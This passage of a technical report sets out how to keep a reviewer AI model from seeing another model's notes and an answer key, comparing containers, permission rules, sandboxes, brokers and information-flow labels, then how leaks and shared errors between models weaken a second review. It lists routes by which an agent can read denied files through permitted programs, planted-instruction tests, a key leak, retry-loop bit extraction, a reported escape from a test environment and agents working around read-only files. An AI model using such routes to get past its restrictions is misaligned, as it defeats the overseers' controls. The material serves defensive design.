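A based its submission on its notes, so different notes would usually have produced a different submission, and B is supposed to respond to the submission. The comparison therefore has to hold the submission fixed and vary only the notes. Alpay and Alpay's definition, which they call noninterference with permitted leakage, does this by comparing only cases in which the permitted information is the same.

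Some useful arrangements can't meet this standard. Suppose B may run a script that compares A's result with the key and prints "pass" or "fail". B's review now depends on the key, but the person in charge may decide this is acceptable. The rule then permits a bounded disclosure by stating what information may get through and how much.

One pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit, but a model that could check one answer at a time could reconstruct a key of 50 true-or-false answers in at most 50 checks. A bound should therefore cover the number of checks as well as the size of each reply.

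### Removing the material before the model runs

The most reliable way to get noninterference is to keep the secret out of the context. Let x stand for everything in B's context. If the secret can affect the review only through x, then

P(review | s) = Σ P(review | x) × P(x | s)

where the sum runs over all possible contexts. The first factor describes the model and the second describes what the harness puts in front of it. If the second factor is the same for every secret, the whole sum is too. This holds however curious, careless or persuadable B is.

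When the notes are in the context, the equation holds only if B responds to different contexts in the same way, which nobody can guarantee. Alpay and Alpay make the same argument about warnings and delimiters, which leave the forbidden item visible. A program can check that a known string is absent from a prompt without predicting what the model would do with it.

The tests used two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In one test, the context contained another customer's secret and a planted request to reveal it. In another, a tool result contained an instruction to choose a forbidden action. The table gives the number of runs that went wrong.

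| Defence | Revealed the secret | Chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Dividing marks around the untrusted text | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Removal of the forbidden item | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

These rates are weak evidence about current models, and with 16 runs per cell, the apparent worsening of the first problem with the marks may be chance. The zeros are unsurprising because a model is unlikely to invent a random marker it has never seen. Exact markers also can't detect a paraphrase, so a clean result would not prove noninterference for A's notes. Removal works only if it catches every copy, including a quotation in another file or a key saved under a different name.

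### The available controls

The controls differ mainly in the kind of rule they can enforce.

| Control | What it can limit | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session with copied files | The text and files B starts with | Anything B's tools can still reach | A new copy for each review |
| Separate account and mounted folders | Which files exist for B, or which it may open | Differences between programs on the same account | Setup and maintenance |
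| Tool list filtered by role | Which tools B can call | What a permitted tool returns | A list for each role |
| Permission rules | Named tools, commands and paths | The same read by a route that no rule names | Upkeep, and refusals of ordinary work |
| Sandbox | Files and network addresses for programs inside it | Tools that run outside it | Some tasks fail or take longer |
| Trusted broker | Which requests and replies get through | Secrets inside a permitted reply | Someone has to build and own it |
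| Information-flow control | Where data goes after something has read it | Data with a wrong or missing label | Labelling, and some lost tasks |

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and find that recent work commonly builds boundaries into the structure of a system instead of leaving them to the prompt. Which control to use depends on whether anything on B's side needs the withheld material. Usually nothing does, and in that case the simplest controls are the strongest.

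### Separate folders and accounts

A container is an isolated environment with its own view of the file system. The person who sets it up can make a folder from the computer visible inside it by mounting the folder. If they mount only a copy of the submission, no command inside the container can open the notes, because the notes don't exist there. With a separate user account, the notes may be on the same disk, but the operating system blocks B's account from opening them.

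Both controls depend on a careful choice of what goes in. A container doesn't protect a secret inside a mounted folder or filter the environment variables that the harness passes along. Dhuri ran coding agents in containers with restricted networks, but accidentally left four companies' access keys in every agent's environment. One agent listed its environment and printed all four keys, though no agent used another company's key.

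Restrictions also make some work harder. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 programming tasks under three policies. The loosest gave the agent full administrator rights. The strictest removed those rights, let the agent write only to a few folders and limited its network access to a fixed list. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

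Seven of the 89 tasks required something that the strictest policy forbids. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 could still be solved under that policy, so most of the failures were due to the agents. The reported losses are slightly too high because the original scoring programs rejected some valid solutions.

A reviewer like B would probably lose less performance, because it mainly reads files and writes a report, while many programming tasks involve installing software or changing system settings. With GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, removing the agent's administrator rights lowered success from 71.9% to 56.6%, and the full policy lowered it only slightly further, to 53.9%. The experiment restricted writing and network access but did not hide files, so it does not directly measure how much hiding A's notes would lower performance.

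### Filters on tools and their results

A program can remove forbidden tools from the list before B sees it. In Uppala's test, this reduced forbidden choices to zero. The method works well when an entire tool is off limits, but B's file tool can open both the submission and the notes, so removing it would also prevent the review.

The tool can instead filter what it returns. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested this with trade certificates that contained both permitted fields and protected ones, such as company names. It counted how often a protected value appeared in the text sent to the model.

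| Control | Protected value reached the model |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 105 of 105 cases |
| Filtered tool list, with this tool permitted | 105 of 105 cases |
| Filter on the tool's result | 0 of 105 cases |

The first two results follow from the design, because neither control acts on output the tool has already produced. The filter had to recognise protected fields in nested and reordered records, and it did so without removing any permitted fields. But it let the protected value through in all seven further cases where the value was outside those fields, for example in free text.

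Lee and Lee then tested nine model configurations under the same controls. The filter did not reduce success on ordinary requests, and 219 of 220 succeeded under every control. Without the filter, three configurations never repeated a protected value in their answers, even though the values were in their contexts. Anyone who checked only the answers would have thought that the prompt was keeping the information out.

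B's search tool could drop every result from outside the submission folder, but this filter could not detect a sentence that A had copied from the notes into the submission. Someone has to decide before B starts whether such a sentence belongs there.

A filter can also guard an outside service. The gate in Dhuri's experiment, a program with no model in it, blocked all 11 of the agents' forbidden requests. Without the gate, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

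### Permission rules and sandboxes

Under permission rules, the harness checks a tool call against a list of patterns before carrying it out. A sandbox takes effect later, when the call runs, by having the operating system restrict the programs that the model starts.

In an exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the reader puts a harmless marker in a file and adds a rule that denies reading it. The rule stops Claude's file tool, but if the reader approves a script that opens the file directly, the script prints the marker. The same script fails when the sandbox is on with file isolation enabled, because Claude Code passes the denied path to the sandbox and the operating system blocks every program inside it from reading the file.

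Using both is a sensible default for most projects. Their limits become clear when a program on the model's side has to read a file that the model must not see.

### A file the compiler may read but the agent may not

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes such a case. Roy uses Claude Code to work on software that simulates fluid flow. Some of the software's files hold unpublished research or models under restrictive licences. If the agent reads them, their contents go into a transcript that leaves the computer. But the compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, needs those files to build the simulator, and the agent has to run the compiler to check its changes.

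Roy's rule is easy to write in an instruction file, but it can't be written in full anywhere else. The three controls that enforce anything work with user accounts, file paths and command text. The agent starts the compiler under its own account, so when a program opens the file, the compiler's read looks the same as the agent's own. The two reads differ only in their purpose and in where the contents end up.

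Roy listed 15 ways a protected file could reach the agent's context and worked out which controls would block each one in this setup.

| Refused by | Number of routes | Kinds of route |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Plain reads with commands on the deny list |
| Sandbox only | 7 | Indirect reads that don't match the listed command text |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The harness's built-in file tool |
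| Neither | 5 | The compiler's other output modes, permitted build steps, version history, tool servers, and scripts that the harness runs automatically |

The container blocked none of the 15, because the protected files had to be inside the mounted project. The five uncovered routes all use a program the rules already allow. The compiler is the hardest case because some of its output modes can print a whole file, but blocking it would stop the build.

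This table is based mostly on reasoning. Roy judged 15 routes against four mechanisms, including the instruction file, making 60 judgements in total. He read four directly from the rules and took five from the vendor's documentation. Another 21 are inferences from that documentation or from how command shells work. The last 30 follow from the setup, because the container exposes every protected file and the instruction file enforces nothing.

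Roy tried two of the routes on a decoy project, where both were refused, and did not try the other 13. A successful attempt on the real files would have leaked them, and a failed one would have shown only that the particular command didn't work. Nobody else checked the classification. The study is therefore good evidence of what this kind of rule can express, but not of how often an agent would take any of the routes.

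Roy's deny list has needed repeated upkeep. Over five weeks, it grew from 14 rules to 488, then 540, 556 and 586, although the protected files stayed the same. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The last added 30 rules but no new names. It corrected an oversight that had left 15 commands on the list blocked for a protected folder but not for a single protected file. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected files, which prevents that particular mistake.

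The rules also interrupted ordinary work. In seven weeks of transcripts, Roy found 64 refused commands. In 54 of these, the harness refused a whole chain of commands because one part had triggered a rule. Roy classified only four refusals as involving protected files, though that count is a lower bound. Most of the rest came from limits on deletion or on where the agent could work.

Other coding tools have similar gaps. According to GitHub documentation quoted by Roy, Copilot's command-line tool and agent mode don't support the setting that excludes files from Copilot's other features. Cursor's ignore file can't block access through the terminal or tool servers, according to Cursor's documentation.

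A control that enforced Roy's rule would have to check each file as a program opens it and identify which program will use the contents. It would have to prevent a program from passing its permission to other programs it starts, and prevent the agent from gaining that permission just by starting the compiler. It would also have to limit what the compiler sends back. Roy found no existing system that stops the agent from granting itself the exception by starting the permitted program.

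B rarely needs anything this complicated, because programs don't usually have to open A's notes during a review. The exception is when A's analysis script reads a table that A left in the notes folder. The person in charge can then move the table into the submission, or run the script elsewhere and give B the output. Either is easier than letting the script read a folder that B isn't allowed to read.

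### A broker between the model and the files

When a program does need the secret, the classical solution is a trusted broker. The broker runs under a separate account, holds the protected files and accepts only a narrow kind of request. In Roy's version, the agent would name a revision of its code, and the broker would build that revision with a recipe the agent can't edit and return a filtered reply.

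An ordinary user can set this up without administrator rights. But it only approximates Roy's rule, because the reply also contains information. A compiler's error message often quotes the faulty line, and the finished program contains numerical constants from the protected models. Roy accepts both, so the arrangement only limits disclosure, and how well it does so depends on the filter.

The broker also slows the work. If it returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent can't see what to fix, but a detailed error message may reveal part of the file. Someone other than the agent also has to maintain the build recipe. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code under development.

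A broker works better for reviewing than for programming. The program that scores B's review against the key can wait until B has finished, then send the result only to the person in charge. B doesn't need the score to write the review, so the reply to B can be empty.

### Labels that follow the data

A path rule protects a file where it is stored, but doesn't protect the file's contents when they appear in a summary or message. Information-flow control labels data and keeps the label attached when a program combines or transforms that data. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from people or programs that aren't allowed to have it, from integrity labels, which keep untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input. Keeping A's notes from B is a confidentiality problem.

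Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft in which a label can be the set of permitted readers. When a result draws on two sources, only readers who may see both may see the result. Applied to the running example, this gives:

- Submission: A, B and the person in charge
- A's notes: A and the person in charge
- A summary of both: A and the person in charge

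The harness would block the summary from entering B's context, even though a tool with broad access had produced it. This addresses two problems that a path rule misses, handovers that leak information and tool servers with too much access, but only if every tool labels its results correctly. Labelling takes work, so *APPA* (2026) offers a way to add labels gradually, with conservative checks for tools that don't have them yet.

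Labels can also cover messages between agents. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label agents, tools and databases, track the paths between them and block forbidden ones. No attack in their tests succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. The researchers assume that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to, so the results don't cover mistakes agents make on their own. A correctly written rule about A's notes would also apply to such mistakes, since it doesn't depend on B's reasons.

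FIDES builds on the dual-model pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* as a defence against planted instructions. One model plans and calls tools, while a second, quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. An ordinary program called the controller stores that text under names such as "variable 1" and gives the first model only the names, so it never receives the text itself.

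Someone could adapt this pattern for B by having a quarantined model read A's notes and answer a fixed question, such as whether the notes give a reason for every excluded clinic. A yes-or-no answer would disclose at most one bit, but a written explanation could give B the reasoning that the separation was meant to withhold. Free-text results are therefore a bigger problem for a blind review than for the pattern's original purpose, which was to keep text from acting as instructions.

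Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use. It also fails if someone tricks the user into copying untrusted text into the first model's conversation. Any mistake in the controller can have the same effect.

Full noninterference is often too strict for a working agent because, as Costa and colleagues point out, the agent could hardly take any publicly visible action after reading something secret. FIDES therefore guarantees a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which blocks direct copying but not hints in the agent's choices. For example, a coordinating agent that had read A's notes might ask B to check the March figures first. The request would contain nothing from the notes but would still point B towards A's concern.

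FIDES stopped every planted instruction in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. With policy checks off, its extra machinery reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, because hiding data in variables meant the policy allowed more actions.

Mistakes in the tracking can undo these guarantees. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, examine CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that extends the dual-model pattern. CaMeL labels the changes a program makes but not the ones it skips, and a skipped change can also reveal a secret. A retry loop outside the tracked part of the system also reveals whether a policy blocked the last attempt, so repeated attempts can extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

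Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents, LLMBDA, with a machine-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof allows a secret to influence whether a program finishes, but otherwise not what it produces. It also bounds the resulting difference between two secrets:

distance ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the program fails to finish with each secret, and the distance is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, the distance is at most 0.03. For programs that always finish, the distance is zero, which is the noninterference equation again. The guarantee still depends on correct labels, and the language lets a programmer deliberately relax a label.

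On a set of banking tasks, an agent written in LLMBDA performed about as well as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's performance. The LLMBDA agent resisted planted instructions in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

A design can also reintroduce a model's judgement at the last step. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), labels track sensitive records, but a separate call to a language model decides whether a proposed output is unrelated to them and safe to release. This check may well catch many leaks, but it can be wrong in the same unpredictable way as any other model output, so it can't guarantee the separation.

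Information-flow control is usually unnecessary for a single reviewer. It becomes worthwhile when many agents exchange messages and some legitimately need both to know the secret and to communicate with B.

### How many written rules have a matching control

In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how often a written instruction can be turned into a setting. A program searched the files for words such as "must" and "never" and found 4,661 candidate rules. A language model classed 870 of them as security rules and judged whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 candidates.

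| Standard for a match | Security rules with a matching control |
|---|---|
| Language model's judgement, with doubtful cases counted as matches | 16.6% |
| One practitioner, if a control could target the command, path or site | 14.3% |
| Both practitioners after resolving disagreements, if a control covered the whole rule | 4.4% |

The range of about 4% to 16% comes more from different standards than from uncertainty about the files. Yan treats the strictest figure as the main result. The controls can match commands and paths, so they can enforce a rule against running a particular command, but they can't enforce a rule against saving passwords in the project because they can't detect a password in a file. Rules with conditions, such as "publish only when making a release", are also difficult because a permission rule can't determine whether a release is being made.

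These percentages apply only to rules that the search found. One practitioner read 50 complete files and identified 95 security rules, of which the search had caught 63 (66.3%). The files came from the top of GitHub's search results, mostly from new and little-known projects. In a second collection, the language model found a match for 25.1% of the rules, though nobody checked those judgements by hand.

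A rule without a built-in control may still have some other protection. The language model classified about half of the 870 rules as ones a script or similar addition could check, but Yan didn't validate that breakdown. The study also didn't look at whether any project had switched on the available built-in controls.

B's role instruction is easier to enforce than most of these rules because it specifies a folder. A reviewer's other instructions may be harder to enforce. For example, no harness has a setting that matches "Judge the analysis on its own evidence." Yan's main complaint is that both kinds of instruction look the same in the file, so the writer can't tell from it which ones a control will enforce.

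### Why keep the instruction

The role instruction is still useful when the separation is enforced, because B can learn the purpose of the separation only from text. For example, if A quotes the notes in its submission, an instruction can tell B not to treat the quotation as independent support for the result, and to report missing material rather than try to reconstruct it. Roy's instruction file has the same advantage over the other three mechanisms, since it can state that the compiler may read a file that the agent may not.

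An instruction also reduces honest mistakes. The scope statements that Qu and colleagues tested did so, at least in their hand-picked scenarios, and Dhuri found a hint of the same effect. In all five runs without the rules file, the agent OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. In the five runs with the file, it never used that token, although in one run it tried a different token and the gate blocked it. Five runs per condition are too few to establish the effect.

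Lee and Lee cite a larger effect from the report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. According to that report, the normal harness and system prompt together could cut the measured tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The figure doesn't show how much the prompt achieves alone.

The instruction can also make an enforced limit work better. Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the restrictions, and the agents met them only as ordinary errors. The additional failures were mostly runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution, and few runs stopped early. Lim and Neo's results suggest one reason, since models without a written policy usually treated a read-only file as an obstacle to get around. If B is told that the notes are missing on purpose, it should waste less time looking for them, though neither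 study tested this combination.

A clear instruction can mislead people into thinking they have enforced the rule. A simple remedy is to record, outside B's prompt, which control enforces each restriction. Any restriction without a control depends on B following its instructions.

### A recommended configuration for model B

For the running example, the goal is noninterference for the answer key, and noninterference for A's notes once the submission is fixed. B needs neither, so the setup can rely on absence and use the other controls as backup:

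1. **Prepare a clean copy.** Copy only the current submission into a new folder. Leave out version history, hidden comments and instruction files. Include any data that the review requires.
2. **Give B its own environment.** Start a new session in a new container, under an account that A doesn't use. Mount the submission as read-only and add one empty folder for B's work. Keep the notes and the key out of the container altogether.
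3. **Remove other sources.** Turn off shared memory, automatic scripts and outside tool servers. Pass in only the environment variables that the harness needs, and limit network access to the model service so that B can't fetch an online copy of the project.
4. **Add a second barrier.** Turn on the harness's sandbox and write permission rules for the same folders. These help if somebody later mounts too much by mistake.
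5. **Check the limits before each run.** Davidovich and colleagues had a program confirm that every restriction was active, and their runs didn't start otherwise. A script for B can do the same by trying to open a harmless marker file outside the permitted folders.
6. **Keep the role instruction.** Tell B that the submission folder contains everything it may use, that the other material is missing on purpose, and that it should report any gaps.
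7. **Score the review afterwards.** Compare B's finished review with the key in a separate environment, and don't send the result back to B.

This configuration still relies on the container software, the harness and the person who prepares the copy. If A quotes its notes in the submission, B will read the quotation, and none of the listed settings will prevent that. Testing is needed to determine whether the separation held in a particular run.

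The full list is worth the effort when there is an answer key to protect. If the only concern is that A's notes might sway an ordinary review, it may be enough to take the first step, start a new session in that folder and give B the role instruction, as long as the rest of the project isn't on the same machine. If it is, B can still search for it, and the separation again depends on B following the instruction.

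## What a leak does to the value of a second model

Keeping A's notes from B is worthwhile only if it makes B's review more valuable. B's review is valuable because B can catch what A missed, so its value depends on whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes. People often call two models independent without checking whether their mistakes overlap.

### Five meanings of "independent"

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence between the writing model and the reviewing model. The table adds independent errors, the kind that calculations of a second opinion's value rely on.

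| Meaning | What it requires of B | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate context | B has not seen the conversation or notes behind the submission | Control what enters B's context |
| No memory of earlier rounds | B reviews the submission once, with no record of a previous review | Start a new session without saved memory |
| No deference | B is not A's subordinate and has no reason to go along with A | Assign the roles accordingly |
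| A different model | B is a different model, usually from another developer | Choose another model |
| Independent errors | A's mistake on an item makes B's mistake on that item no more likely | No setting provides it, so someone has to measure it |

A common recommendation is to have a different model start a fresh, read-only review in which it sees only the change and the current code. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* advises this because the builder's diagnosis would anchor a second check. But Song points out that a different model may still have similar training data and make correlated errors.

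In practice, two models make independent errors only if their contexts are separate. If model B reads model A's verdict and gives it any weight, A's mistakes make B's more likely. Even with separate contexts, both models may make the same mistake because they learned the same misconception in training or find the same defect hard to spot.

### The cost of a copied verdict

Suppose a submission has a defect and each reviewer, working alone, misses it with probability m = 0.3. In the running example, the first review is A's check of its own work, and A records the verdict in its notes. If the errors are independent, both models miss the defect with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

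Now suppose that with probability q, B sees A's verdict and copies it. Otherwise B judges for itself. The probability that both miss the defect becomes

q × m + (1 − q) × m² = m² + q m(1 − m)

This is 0.111 at q = 0.1 and 0.195 at q = 0.5. At q = 1 it is 0.3, and B adds nothing.

A misses 30 of every 100 defects. An independent B catches 21 of those 30, while a B that copies A half the time catches 10.5 on average. In general, if B copies A a fraction q of the time, it loses that fraction of the extra defects it would have caught.

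Scoring B alone doesn't reveal this loss. A and B each miss 30% of defects, so B's miss rate stays at 30% however often it copies A's verdicts. If A is the better reviewer, a leak improves B's score even though the pair catches fewer defects. Suppose A misses 20% of defects and B misses 40%. With q = 0.5, B's miss rate falls to 30%, but the share of defects that both miss rises from 8% to 14%.

### How much to trust two passes

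The person in charge usually wants to know how likely a submission is to be defective after it has passed both reviews. Suppose that 20% of submissions have a defect and that the reviewers never raise false alarms, so a sound submission always passes. If r is the probability that every reviewer misses a defect, Bayes' rule gives

P(defect | all pass) = 0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8)

| Reviews passed | r | Remaining chance of a defect |
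|---|---|---|
| One | 0.300 | 7.0% |
| Two, independent | 0.090 | 2.2% |
| Two, with q = 0.1 | 0.111 | 2.7% |
| Two, with q = 0.5 | 0.195 | 4.6% |

With q = 0.5, someone who assumes independence will estimate the risk at 2.2%, but the actual risk is more than twice that. The second pass is still useful because it lowers the risk from 7.0%.

Treating two reviewers as independent when one sometimes copies the other causes a larger relative error when the reviewers are better. If each reviewer misses a fraction m of defects and the second copies the first with probability q, both miss a defect 1 + q(1 − m)/m times as often as they would if they were independent. At q = 0.5, this factor is about 2.2 for reviewers that miss 30% of defects and 10.5 for reviewers that miss 5%.

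### Why agreement can't reveal a leak

The same formula applies when nothing has leaked. If two reviewers never see each other's work but their errors have a correlation of q, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together, both miss a defect with probability m² + q m(1 − m). The chances that both catch it and that they disagree also match those in the copying model. At q = 0.5, the reviewers agree on 79% of defective submissions, compared with 58% if their errors are independent. Either a leak or shared training could produce the higher figure, and it is impossible to tell which from the verdicts alone.

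Some of the correlation can come from the defects themselves. Suppose half of all defects are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. The average miss rate is still 30%. Even if the reviewers' errors are independent within each group, both reviewers miss (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 13% of all defects. Their errors then have a correlation of about 0.19 without any leak or shared training.

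A leak adds to any existing correlation c, and copying with probability q raises it to c + q(1 − c). With c = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the total is 0.55, and the remaining chance of a defect after two passes is 4.9%. Perfect separation would lower that only to 4.6%. If the reviewers were otherwise independent, the same leak would raise the chance from 2.2% to 2.7%. Hard separation therefore helps more when the two models have little else in common.

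### Programs written apart that failed together

Doubts about whether errors are independent predate language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. Calculations of the system's reliability assume that programs written separately fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million random cases.

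Each program was very reliable on its own, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases, judging by the reported test statistic. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Copying between students is unlikely to explain the common faults, because those examined in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with limited precision. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. They also suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

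Proponents of N-version programming disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original result covers only one small program written mostly by inexperienced programmers, but a recent repetition with AI supports it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding tools running 23 models and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents had calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing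 them, which the task required.

In both experiments, separate work did not prevent shared misunderstandings. The agents' training data may have overlapped, and everyone worked from the same specification. A and B have this problem too if they start from the same ambiguous description of the data.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which had 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came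 from different companies.

These figures matter most when two models do the same analysis and their matching answers look like confirmation. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had got wrong, so the figures do not measure how often two models err on the same question. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since even unrelated solvers would favor some wrong answers over others. A newer legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

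Other studies measured whether models make errors on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used benchmark questions with checkable answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates.

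| Task | Models | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better response (Hossain and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| Choosing the better response (Hossain and colleagues) | Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 |
| Mixed benchmark questions (Chen) | 15 models from nine families | 0.46 between families, 0.53 within |
| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 |
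| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 15 small models | 0.64–0.67 by robust measures |

The forecasts and estimates have errors of different sizes, so their correlations can't be used directly in the formula for missed defects. Forecasters also tend to err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Still, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

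The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 91% to 93% of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts, close to the factor of 7.4 that the formula gives for m = 0.08 and q = 0.56. When one of these models was wrong, another was therefore wrong roughly 60% of the time. By a standard approximation, n judges with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as this many independent ones:

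n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, the result is about 1.4. Some of this correlation may come from labeling mistakes, since a wrong label counts against every judge that chose the better response. Accurate judges have few real errors, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation more.

Using another developer's model seems to help only a little. Chen's correlations are slightly lower between model families than within them. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), one model audited evidence that other models had proposed for or against a claim. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent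 of those of a separate judge.

Starting another session of the same model helps only with random error. In the study of numerical estimates, each model had a typical error on each question, and its separate runs varied randomly around that error. Averaging many runs removes the random variation but leaves the typical error.

With more than two reviewers, even a correct average correlation can be misleading. Chen found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of 330 maths problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

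### How far a shown answer moves a model

A leak does harm only if B's verdict moves towards A's. Researchers can measure this by asking a model a question alone and then showing it someone else's answer, but the model may change its mind just because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any other answer. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to match another copy's answer when the copies could see what the others had chosen.

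Newer models also conform, mostly towards answers they might have given anyway. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models to fill a blank in a sentence, then to choose between the model's favourite word and another word it had also used. The model chose the other word 22 percentage points more often after reading that one participant had picked it, and 49 points more often after reading that ten had. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. There was almost no shift when the participants picked a word with a clearly different meaning.

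Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so the models could switch answers without making them much worse. Many judgements in a data analysis also have more than one reasonable answer, such as whether to exclude an odd value. B is probably most easily swayed on these judgements, where a separate opinion would be most useful.

When a question has a right answer, the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models by showing them a unanimous wrong answer from their peers. On average, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of fact-recall questions.

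A leaked verdict can sway a second model even when no source is named. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer that appeared in the text without a speaker swayed the model in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. Both rates are so high that they probably don't carry over to current leading models, but the comparison suggests that removing A's name from the notes would not make the notes harmless. When models dropped a correct answer, they gave the new wrong one an average probability of 92%, so B's confidence is not evidence that it judged independently.

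Two studies come closer to B's work. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an earlier analysis had found pieces of code either safe or vulnerable, then asked the models whether the code was vulnerable. On a measure based on detections and false alarms, the two conditions differed by an average of 23.5%. The earlier verdict made models more or less willing to report a vulnerability but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

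Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, give figures that can be read as estimates of q. They asked GPT-4.1 to classify 441 commercial messages that people had already labelled. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it worked alone but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label, a drop of 48%. The older classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, and for these the prompt included a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1 switched to that label in 10.2% of the cases it had got right alone.

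In the copying model, these results give q values of about 0.48 and 0.10. The higher value comes from messages that had already fooled one classifier, shown with the label that had fooled it. This fits the finding that plausible answers have more influence, and suggests that copying is most common on the items where a second opinion is most needed. But GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the prompt with the label also described the item as a revision. In a separate test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, eight models scored short texts from 0 to 5. A low earlier score reduced their scores by an average of 0.05 points for code reviews and 0.34 points for factual answers.

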